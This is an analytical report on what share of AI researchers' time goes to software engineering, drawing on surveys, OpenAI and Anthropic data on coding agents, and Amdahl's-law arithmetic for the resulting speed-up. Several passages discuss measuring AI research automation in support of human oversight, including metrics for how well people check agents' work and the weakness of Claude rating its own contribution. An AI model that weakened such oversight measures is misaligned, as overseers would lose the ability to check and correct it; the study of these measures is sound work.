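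The working week in the Microsoft survey includes work that a research team may have much less of, such as answering customers' support requests. The company was also in the middle of a security drive, and Kumar and colleagues spread the survey over a month to reduce the drive's effect. Only 8% of the 6,000 people they invited completed the survey, and they answered from memory. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI researchers, or even the engineers who work with them, spend a fifth of their time on code. But it does suggest that the earlier example of an infrastructure engineer who spends 90% of the week on engineering is on the high side, so a company can't estimate its engineering share by counting the people with "engineer" in their job title.

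Other surveys give very different numbers. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reviews some of them and reports that active coding takes up roughly 11 to 16% of the week in surveys with detailed lists of activities. One of the studies it cites, of 5,971 Microsoft developers, concludes that they "spend little time on development". Another survey puts coding above 60%, but it also counts related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

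The broader definition probably explains only some of this gap. At Microsoft, coding and debugging take up about 20% of the time. Refactoring and writing tests are not among the five largest activities, so adding them would bring the total to perhaps 30%, half of the 60% figure. The rest of the gap may come from surveying different people or asking the question differently. People asked to sum up a whole week will probably say it was mostly coding, and leave out the compliance forms and long meetings that a list of 16 categories would remind them of.

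Owen's interviewees were in the second position, as were Gao and the supercomputing engineer. Their accounts are good evidence that engineering takes more time than planning, but much weaker evidence that it takes more than half of all working hours, because people asked about their work tend to leave out the parts of the day that don't feel like work.

Screen recordings don't depend on people remembering how they spent their time. For METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers labelled what developers were doing in recordings of 74 issues (separate tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature). The developers were allowed to use AI on only some of the issues. On those, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing instructions for the AI, waiting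 for it and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often.

The recordings cover only developers' time on a coding task, not meetings or the rest of the week, and the developers were not AI researchers. Even so, the recordings show why a baseline share of engineering time is hard to compare with a later one. The share falls once AI does some of the typing if engineering means typing code, but it may hardly change if engineering includes instructing the AI and checking its work.

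In one small project, engineering was still the researcher's largest task after AI agents had taken over other work. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a ten-day study in which agents wrote all the multiple-choice exam questions and the researcher worked for about 80 hours. Defining the problem took 8 hours, collecting and formatting source material took 10, and building, testing and running the pipeline took 42 (52.5%), although AI also generated some of the code. Much of the 42 hours went on scripts to read scanned pages, merge files and match questions to textbook passages, and on finding out why the scripts had failed. These are one person's approximate figures, from a project far smaller than anything at a frontier company.

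## What company records show about the mix of work

AI companies have calendars, records of training jobs and logs of what their coding agents do, so they could measure the mix of work far better than an interviewer who relies on people's memories. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, has a section on this, titled "Where researchers allocate their time".

That section of OpenAI's report should be the most direct evidence on the engineering share, but The Rundown AI's news summary of the report, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), gives figures only for agent use, spending and success rates, not for how researchers divide their time. The evidence about OpenAI therefore has to come from its agents' records, which are much less direct.

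Outside analysts have also lacked measurements of how researchers spend their time. In July, METR (2026) estimated what Anthropic's growing code output might mean for its researchers, and one of its calculations assumed that they had spent 50% of their time coding before AI.

Even a precise figure from OpenAI for autumn 2026 could not serve as a baseline share, because it would describe work after agents had taken over much of the coding. The figure would also depend on who counts as a researcher, and OpenAI, as noted earlier, applies the word to everyone in its research organisation. If half of them run experiments and spend 30% of their time on engineering, while the other half build infrastructure and spend 80% on it, the overall share is 55%. If the company then hires until 70% of the staff run experiments, the share falls to 45%, even though neither group has changed how it divides its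 time.

Engineering could become a smaller share of a company's work because of changes in who it hires, as well as new tools. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior jobs make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge and implementation.

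### What OpenAI's agents work on

Epoch AI proposed its task list partly as a framework for other studies, such as surveys of AI researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI used the list to classify the tokens that coding agents in its research organisation had used since January. This table shows the kinds of work that OpenAI singled out and which definitions of engineering cover each one.

| Kind of work | Agent tokens, January to August 2026 | Engineering under which definition |
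|---|---|---|
| Research and infrastructure code | Largest category in January, and grew | Narrow for experiment code, middle for infrastructure |
| Technical help | Notable growth | Depends on the problem |
| Monitoring runs | Notable growth | Broad |
| High-level planning | Still a minimal fraction in August | None |

Every category grew in absolute terms, so agents did more coding as well as more monitoring. The growth in monitoring means that researchers found more kinds of work to give them. A shift from code to monitoring would not change the engineering share of tokens under the broad definition, but would lower it under the narrow one.

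Technical help is harder to classify. An agent that explains why a job crashed is probably debugging, but one that explains how a colleague's software works is doing something closer to studying, which none of the three definitions includes.

OpenAI also has some evidence about how people seek technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours, where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time on other improvements to its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions per day in one of the main internal support channels. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

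This suggests that agents replaced some of the work of both the researchers who ask for help and the colleagues who answer them. A time log might record the colleague's hour as communication and the researcher's as debugging, even though both spent it on the same fault. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because the number of posts doesn't show how long each problem took, and OpenAI says the reports that agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting are anecdotal.

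### Why tokens are a poor guide to hours

The token figures cover only the work that researchers delegate to agents, so the large share of code and small share of planning don't describe the whole job. Researchers give agents the work that agents do well, and a task that nobody delegates produces no tokens, however long it takes. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This work takes human time but adds little to the agents' logs.

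Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour among a much wider group of users. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Most of these users were presumably not AI researchers, but the pattern fits OpenAI's figures, since people can do a lot of planning even when the agent's output contains very little.

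People also hand over to AI the work they would rather avoid. According to *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 44% of the work Claude assisted with at the company in 2025 was tasks engineers would not enjoy. So the mix of tasks in the logs partly reflects what people dislike doing.

Code also takes far more tokens to write than a decision does, and mistakes add to the total. An agent that fails four times before it succeeds will usually use more tokens than one that completes the same task on the first try. Monitoring also adds tokens, because an agent can check a training run every few minutes all night, while a person might check it twice before going to bed.

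The number of tokens produced per hour of human attention also varies. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, the number of consecutive actions Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. A researcher who gave the same number of instructions would therefore have set off about twice as much agent activity. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject, so an expert's hour may produce more tokens than a beginner's.

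The two measures can diverge widely. In an invented example, a researcher works 40 hours a week in both January and August, but by August her agent does most of the coding.

| Activity | Her hours, January | Her hours, August | Agent tokens, January | Agent tokens, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 20 | 10 | 0.90 million | 18.0 million |
| Watching runs | 8 | 4 | 0.05 million | 5.5 million |
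| Planning and interpreting | 12 | 26 | 0.05 million | 0.5 million |

Under the broad definition, engineering falls from 70% of her hours to 35%, while its share of the agent's tokens rises from 95% to about 98%. The hours she spends planning and interpreting more than double, but these tasks' share of the tokens drops from 5% to 2%. Anyone who saw only the tokens would wrongly conclude that engineering had become a larger part of her work.

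A few heavy users can also dominate a company-wide total. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. In a simple sum of tokens, that person would count roughly as much as a dozen typical colleagues. If the heaviest users mostly build infrastructure, the total will show a lot of infrastructure code even if most researchers rarely work on it. OpenAI says its figures cover most, but not all, agent use.

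The name "coding agent" can also mislead, because people use these tools for work other than software. OpenAI reports that its average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their output tokens on Codex, the company's coding agent, and few of them can be spending most of the day on software. The 50-fold growth in researchers' output tokens mentioned earlier was about twice the growth in the engineering department, where median use rose 27-fold, but this is weak evidence that researchers' work shifted toward engineering.

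Running time avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how many lines an agent writes. In the November report, according to The Rundown AI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. Fortune (2026) described the September ratio of 3.1 to 1 as more than three days of "research output" for every day of human work, although OpenAI had measured only how long the agents ran.

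The token classification is therefore better evidence of what work agents do than of how people spend their time. It bears on the premise that AI can do the engineering, which the next section discusses. The dominance of code in January is consistent with engineering having a high baseline share of the work, but also with engineering taking a third of the week and agents being useful for little else.

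### The mix of tasks at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic counts writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing model training as engineering, which roughly matches the broad definition.

Anthropic's best-known data on its mix of tasks date from August 2025, before most of the changes at OpenAI. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and analysed records of how staff used Claude Code. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work. Technical staff used it most often for debugging and understanding code.

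This fits what Owen's interviewees said a year earlier about how much debugging their work involved. But people may use Claude often for something that takes little of their time. A person might ask Claude about an error ten times in a day, spend two minutes on each question, and then spend the whole afternoon on one experiment plan. Understanding code also falls outside the narrow definition unless someone is reading the code to fix it.

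The 60% doesn't measure engineering's share of the work either, because staff can use Claude for memos as well as programs, and some presumably still did part of their programming without it. The figure also combines answers from engineers and researchers, who may divide their weeks very differently.

*How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that 27% of the work Claude assisted with would not otherwise have been done. This included small fixes, tools that were nice to have, and exploratory work that had previously taken too much effort to be worthwhile. Small quality-of-life improvements, which the staff called "papercuts", made up 8.6% of tasks.

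If Claude assisted with 60% of all work, and 27% of that was new, then about 16% of all work was new. This is a rough estimate, because the two percentages may not be shares of the same thing. New work also means that automation need not shrink engineering's share. Suppose engineering made up 60 of every 100 units of work, and all 16 new units were engineering. Without the new tasks, engineering would have been 44 units out of 84, or 52%. Automation would therefore have raised engineering's share from 52% to 60%.

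The effect on human hours would be smaller, because Claude did part of the new work. Some of that work was exploratory and may have been closer to research than to engineering. Still, people do more of something when it takes less effort, so some of the hours that agents save on old code can go into new code.

By 2026, supervising agents had become a separate task. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents' sequences of jobs and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

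The three definitions of engineering do not cover meta-work, but they can be extended to it. Building a tool to display agents' activity is software engineering under the middle definition, because the tool is shared infrastructure. Watching the agents is similar to watching a training run, so it counts as engineering under the broad definition, at least when the agents are doing engineering. A person who checks an agent's reasoning as it interprets an experiment is doing research.

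The engineering share therefore falls much less if it includes supervising the AI, as with the software developers in the screen recordings. Wilmers and colleagues studied the whole company, not just its research staff. The finding about reading time shows how much text agents produce, since few people would try to read all of it.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research and development is done by AI. The Rundown AI reports that the index weights tasks by human working time. This requires an estimate of how long people spend on each task, which is close to the data needed to calculate engineering's share of the work.

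The result depends on whether the weights are based on working hours from before or after agents arrived. Suppose coding and research each took 20 hours before agents. If agents cut coding to 5 hours and research still took 20, coding would get a weight of 50% based on the old hours and 20% based on the new ones. An index with the new weights could fall as agents improved, because the tasks they did best would count for less.

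### A proposal to measure researchers' time

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that AI companies directly track how researchers spend their time, as one of several metrics for measuring the automation of AI research. The others include staff surveys, headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of spending that goes to capital.

They want the metric for two purposes. The first is to find out how much of the work AI has taken over. If agents can do an engineering task in tests but researchers still spend as long on it as before, something is keeping the agents from taking it over. For this purpose, they rate time allocation as informative but somewhat harder to collect than headcount or compute figures, which a company can take from records it already keeps.

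The second purpose is to see how automation affects human oversight of AI research. Agents that take over routine coding could free people to check more of the agents' work. But Chan and colleagues note that people could also use the time to make models more capable, which might increase the need for checking. Records of how people spend their hours would help show which is happening. For this purpose, they include time allocation among the most feasible metrics to start with, because the alternatives include detailed reviews of how well past oversight worked, which take the most effort of any oversight metric on their list.

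They suggest that outside organisations, such as non-profit research groups, develop time-tracking software that companies could use to collect the data. This seems sensible, because if several companies used the same software and categories, their figures would be much easier to compare than OpenAI's tokens and Anthropic's survey answers are now.

Chan and colleagues' categories roughly follow Owen's stages, which count most of the coding as "designing experiments". The Epoch task list would work better because its entries are more specific, but people won't keep sorting their days into more than sixty tasks for long. A dozen categories that separated coding, performance work, infrastructure, monitoring, supervising agents and interpreting results would be enough to calculate software engineering's share under all three definitions.

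Background software can record which program is open and for how long. It misses the thinking people do away from their computers, and, like Owen's proposed screen recordings, it has trouble with hours when someone does two things at once. Agents make such hours more common. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

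Alternatively, a company could interrupt people at random moments and ask what they are doing. If 100 researchers answered five times a day for 20 working days, the company would have 10,000 answers. For an activity that took up half their time, the margin of error would be about one percentage point if the answers were independent. The real margin would be larger, because someone who is debugging at eleven is quite likely to be debugging at noon. Even so, this would be far better than asking eight people to describe a typical day. The main drawback is that the interruptions would most disrupt work that needs long concentration.

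People may also change their answers when they know a manager could read them. At a company that values research taste highly, few would want to report spending a whole week fixing scripts. Chan and colleagues recognise that individual privacy and commercial secrecy could be obstacles, and suggest that companies share sensitive metrics only with outside auditors or important government decision-makers. This would protect staff better than publishing the metrics, but other researchers could not check or use them.

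A change in hours could also have several causes. If coding drops from 40% of the week to 20%, agents may be doing more of it, the company may have hired more managers, or a large infrastructure project may have ended. Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together. For instance, a company could use headcount by type of job to separate the effect of hiring from changes in what people do.

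Spending more hours on oversight doesn't necessarily improve it. Chan and colleagues worry that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A team might then spend twice as long on review and still catch fewer mistakes. Data on time allocation would show the extra hours, but detecting the decline would require a study of which errors got through.

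The biggest limitation of time tracking for measuring the engineering share is that it can't recover a baseline. A company that began recording hours in late 2026 could follow the mix of work from then on, but it would have to reconstruct 2024 from old calendars, code histories and people's recollections. It could ask a few researchers to work without agents for a month and time them, but that would be expensive, and researchers used to agents would probably write code more slowly than they did in 2024.

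## How much of the engineering AI agents now do

In 2024, all eight of Owen's interviewees expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it took over forming hypotheses or interpreting results. The argument that automated engineering speeds up AI progress needs more than this prediction, because it assumes that AI really can do the engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic published several relevant figures in 2026, but they run from 25% to over 90%. One reason for the spread is that they support four different claims. In the invented attention project, the claims would mean the following:

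- AI wrote the code: the agent typed the new attention routine, though the researcher may have told it what to do at every step.
- AI finished the task: she asked for the routine and got one that worked, without having to step in.
- AI led the work: she now routinely hands over this kind of job in a sentence or two, then supervises and approves the result.
- AI replaced the person: the company needs fewer hours of human work than before, or fewer people.

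News reports often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another. For example, an agent can write every line of a program that doesn't work, and a researcher whose agent finishes ten tasks a day may still work 50 hours a week.

### Code written

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code.

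Anthropic's leaders have also publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is a count of only the lines merged to production, the code that runs the company's working systems. Anthropic considers it conservative because the count misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and because the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. The higher figure covers code more relevant to research, since researchers discard many of their experiments without merging them, but it is an estimate rather than a count.

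Neither figure shows how much less code people write. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now merges 500, of which an agent wrote 400. The agent's share is 80%, but the engineer still writes 100 lines a day. Anthropic's numbers look somewhat similar. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that engineer wrote a fifth of the new total, as in the example, that would be 1.6 times everything they merged before.

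People at Anthropic probably type much less code than they used to. One employee said "it's now been ~5 months since I last wrote any code myself", and much of the 20% of code not credited to Claude may also have been written by Claude or generated automatically. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that productivity rises much less than a high AI share of code suggests, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

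The quality of the code affects how much work is left for people. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about it, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

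### Tasks finished

A better test of the premise is whether agents can complete engineering tasks without help. OpenAI estimated this for its own researchers in its November 2026 report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

| Time the task would take a person | Finished without human help, March 2026 | Finished without human help, October 2026 |
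|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but they still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning.

Nobody timed people doing these tasks. For a similar analysis in September, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish, which probably removed some of the work where success is hard to define. It updated its method for the November comparison, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

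These success rates are much lower than benchmark results would suggest. METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. In early 2026, that length was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At about the same time, OpenAI's agents finished only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. The difference in models may explain some of the gap, but benchmark tasks also come with everything needed to solve them and a fixed scoring method. A researcher's request may depend on a colleague's undocumented code or on an expectation that the researcher never wrote down.

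Researchers also choose what to delegate, and this choice affects the success rate. Suppose agents finish 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26 of every 100 delegated tasks are routine, agents finish 23% overall. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate 72 routine tasks in every 100, agents finish 46%. This reproduces the whole rise from March to October without any change in the agents' ability. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents.

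I doubt this explains most of the rise. OpenAI found that over the year researchers delegated more high-level work and more long tasks, which should have made success harder. Within one time band, though, the tasks could have become easier or harder, and we can't tell which from the published rates.

The choice of tasks also makes it hard to tell how much of all engineering agents can do, because tasks that researchers keep for themselves aren't counted. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October, the 46% of delegated tasks that agents finished unaided would be only 23% of all such tasks. Agents might have managed some of the others, but researchers presumably kept back many that they expected agents to get wrong.

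People often had to help with the longer tasks. Over roughly the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents finished 13% of these tasks alone, they must have finished more than 26% in total, counting those where someone stepped in. (This is only a rough figure, because it combines estimates from two versions of OpenAI's method.)

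An intervention might be one sentence or an afternoon of close direction. Even one sentence requires someone who understands the task well enough to see that the agent has gone wrong. In the attention project, if an agent misplaced the window by one position, the researcher could correct it in a few seconds, but only if she noticed that the loss was implausibly low.

Anthropic's success rates look higher. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates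 it would normally have taken two to three days.

However, the 76% doesn't show that Claude was better than OpenAI's agents, because Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long they would take a person. Anthropic also used a different test of success, in which a Claude model judged whether the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. A session could pass even if the user guided the agent with ten well-chosen instructions.

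### Easy and hard engineering

OpenAI's average covers tasks with very different success rates. From 1 August to 18 October, its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference (running a finished model) and serving (delivering its answers to many users at once).

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. This is too harsh, because the 25% covers only tasks that agents finished alone. The other 75% can include tasks that they finished after someone corrected them, and a researcher who has to correct one line still saves most of the work.

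The gap is still surprising, because people built coding agents to write code. Part of the explanation may be that most checks on a training run find nothing wrong, so an agent can often succeed by correctly reporting no problems. Serving code, by contrast, has to be correct and fast on many chips at once, and some mistakes appear only under heavy load.

A score of 79% is also less impressive if the remaining 21% includes the serious faults. An agent that handles every harmless fluctuation in the loss but misses a fault like the repeated random seed in Hugging Face's training run would score well, and the team would still lose a trillion tokens of training.

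How much these two results matter depends on the definition of engineering. Monitoring counts as engineering only under the broad definition. In the invented 50-hour week, watching and restarting runs took 4 of the 35 hours of broadly defined engineering, so even a perfect monitoring agent would take over only about 11% of those hours. Serving code counts under the middle definition, but some of it supports products rather than research, so agents could do badly at serving code and still do most of the coding for experiments.

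Agents are good at writing some kinds of code that has to run fast. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

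The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean a real training run could go 52 times faster. But the task is performance engineering, which one of Owen's interviewees cited in 2024 as an example of the deep reasoning AI lacked. The agent has advantages in this test that it wouldn't have in most serving work: someone else has set the goal, each attempt is scored quickly, and the correctness checks already exist.

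According to Anthropic, Claude can carry out well-specified experiments and work out how to solve loosely described engineering problems, but it is much weaker at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. This suggests that whether AI can take over a task depends less on whether the task is engineering or research than on whether it involves choosing goals. Deciding which part of a data pipeline to rebuild next quarter is an engineering decision, but agents may take it over later than they take over running an ablation, which most people would call research.

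### Work led

Success rates cover only tasks delegated to AI. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimates the share of all the company's AI research and development that AI does. The index uses the Epoch task list's levels, which run from 0 to 5. At level 4, which Anthropic calls AI-led, a person only supervises and approves. The collaborative level is presumably 3, at which a person still directs the work closely.

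In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. More than 90% was at the collaborative level or higher, and none was at level 5, where AI works without human involvement. By subtraction, at least 64% was collaborative, so the most common arrangement by far was a person directing Claude closely.

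In February, Claude had led less than 1%. A smaller change in how people work can produce a jump that big in six months, because the index counts a task as led only once it reaches level 4, and Claude may write nearly all the code at both level 3 and level 4.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, then organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

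The weighting affects the result as much as the ratings do. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take. Suppose a team spends one hour a week updating settings files and nine hours debugging, and Claude leads only the first. Claude then leads half of the tasks but only 10% of the weighted work. The weighting makes the index more useful than a count of tasks for judging how much labour AI could save.

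Using Claude to rate its own contribution is an obvious weakness. Having a separate Claude assign the levels only partly fixes this, because the two models are likely to make the same mistakes. It is hard to guess whether any error would favor Claude or people. Claude might give itself too much credit because its own output fills the records, or give people too much by treating a one-word approval in Slack as serious supervision. Having staff rate a few hundred of the same tasks would show how far their ratings differ from Claude's.

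Relying on records can also undercount time spent thinking. A researcher who spends a morning thinking about why a result looks odd may leave only one message behind. AI is least likely to lead this kind of work, so the 26% may be somewhat high.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the concern behind the index as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads by making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Level 4 doesn't require such decisions. If Claude repairs a data pipeline from a short request and an engineer approves the repair, Claude has led that task without having any say in what the company researches. So the 26% doesn't mean that Claude directs a quarter of Anthropic's research.

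METR interviewed Anthropic staff and studied internal data between August and October 2026 for an outside assessment of the company. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI mostly helps researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". This agrees with the index's finding that nothing had reached level 5, but the assessment doesn't test the 26% figure.

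Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like this one. That would help, because Anthropic has reasons to want a high number. A high number could help sell Claude, and it would add urgency to the call for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made days before the company published the index.

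### Research interns and agent-workdays

The evidence that agents have replaced people's labour is much thinner, although two of OpenAI's best-known figures sound as if they measure exactly that.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the September deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

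OpenAI's definition describes tasks rather than a job. It sets no minimum success rate, and "under human direction" allows any amount of help, so it is consistent with the results above, in which agents still finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone a month after the announcement. Their unaided success rate on tasks of several days was probably lower. A human intern also fails often and needs direction, so the name has some basis. But an intern is expected to learn the job and notice when something outside the assignment has gone wrong, and the definition includes neither requirement.

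The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, mentioned earlier, comes from the same OpenAI report and measures only how long the agents ran. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time humans worked.

A researcher can reach 3.1 without any agent doing a full day's useful work. Suppose she runs four agents for four hours in the afternoon and one overnight for nine. That makes 25 agent-hours, or about 3.1 eight-hour days. All 25 hours would count even if two of the afternoon agents were trying different fixes for the same bug, only one of which she will keep, and the overnight agent failed in its first hour and spent the other eight repeating the mistake.

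The figure can also understate what agents do, because they sometimes work much faster than people. In the incident at Anthropic, Claude did two or three days' work in two hours. If all of OpenAI's agents had been that productive, their 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher workday would have equalled 25 to 37 days of human work. OpenAI claims nothing close to this, so most of its agents' time must produce far less. Because an agent-hour has no fixed equivalent in human hours, the ratio can't be converted into a number of people.

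eWeek makes a similar point, writing that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. Even "how much work" is generous, since a slow agent adds more to the total than a quick one that does the same job.

The best evidence that agents have replaced some human labour is the fall in requests for technical support at OpenAI, described earlier, because colleagues there stopped spending time on that support. An Anthropic employee described a similar change, saying that people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster, the employee said, but "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration". These tasks are small parts of many people's jobs, and the OpenAI team that stopped holding help sessions spent the time on other work.

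OpenAI staff's contributions to safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September 2026, which the company attributed partly to new hires and staff who transferred from other work. Udinmwen's article quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

Researchers value the agents highly. In a survey in the November report, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents, which for a team of ten means preferring six people with agents to ten without. But the question was hypothetical, and nobody had to make the cuts. The teams had also already reorganised their work around the agents, so the agents may be worth more to them than to a team that had never used them.

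AI agents may complete a very large amount of work without replacing any human labour. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so it saved people almost no working hours.

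## How a share of time turns into a speed-up

Even if agents made all engineering ten times faster, research would speed up by much less, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. The overall speed-up is usually calculated with Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines that speed up only part of a program, but it applies equally well to people's hours.

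### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of a researcher's time, 60 on engineering and 40 on everything else. If agents make the engineering ten times as fast, it takes 6 hours of her time, while the rest still takes 40. The project now takes 46 hours, so the speed-up is 100/46, or about 2.2.

To write this as a formula, let p be the baseline share of engineering and s the speed-up of engineering. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the other work plus p/s for the engineering. The overall speed-up, S, is the old time divided by the new:

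S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p). With a baseline share of 60%, the limit is 2.5, because the researcher would still have 40 hours of work even if engineering took no time. Most of the possible gain comes from making engineering the first 10 times faster. Going from 10 times as fast to 100 times as fast raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to just under 2.5.

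| Baseline share | Speed-up if engineering is twice as fast | Speed-up if it is ten times as fast | Ceiling | Engineering's share of remaining hours at ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 | 29% |

Whether the baseline share was 50% or 80% makes little difference to the speed-up while agents are only modestly helpful, but a large one once they are very good. The definition of engineering matters in the same way. In the invented 50-hour week, engineering took 34% of the time under the narrow definition and 70% under the broad one, which limits the speed-up to 1.5 times and 3.3 times respectively.

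The last column is easy to misread. When the baseline share is 60%, engineering falls to 13% of the remaining hours, and everything else rises from 40% to 87%. These shares change only because engineering takes less time. The researcher spends no more time on planning or interpretation than before, so if a company reported this change, it would not be evidence that its researchers now think more deeply about each experiment.

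OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, which follows from the same arithmetic. Before agents, doing all the non-engineering work twice as fast would have saved 20 hours out of 100, a speed-up of 1.25. After agents, it would save 20 hours out of 46, a speed-up of about 1.8.

### Uneven gains and the cost of review

A single figure for the speed-up of engineering can hide a lot of variation. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's July analysis of Anthropic's code output, considered a case in which AI's speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of its speed-up on low-stakes code. In that case, if work on throwaway scripts goes 27 times as fast, work on code that a large training run depends on goes only 3 times as fast.

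Suppose the researcher's 60 hours of engineering are split equally between these two kinds of code. The scripts now take about 1 hour and the high-stakes code takes 10, so her project takes 51 hours, a speed-up of just under 2. Using the simple average of 27 and 3, which is 15, would have given a project speed-up of about 2.3. The correct average is the original 60 hours divided by the 11 that remain, or about 5.4. It depends mostly on the code that is sped up least, so large speed-ups on easy code add little.

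This calculation has so far left out the time the researcher spends checking the agents' work. Suppose she spends a quarter of an hour on review for every hour the engineering used to take her. That adds 15 hours, so the project takes 40 + 6 + 15 = 61 hours and the speed-up drops from 2.2 to 1.6. Even if the coding were instant, the speed-up would be only about 1.8.

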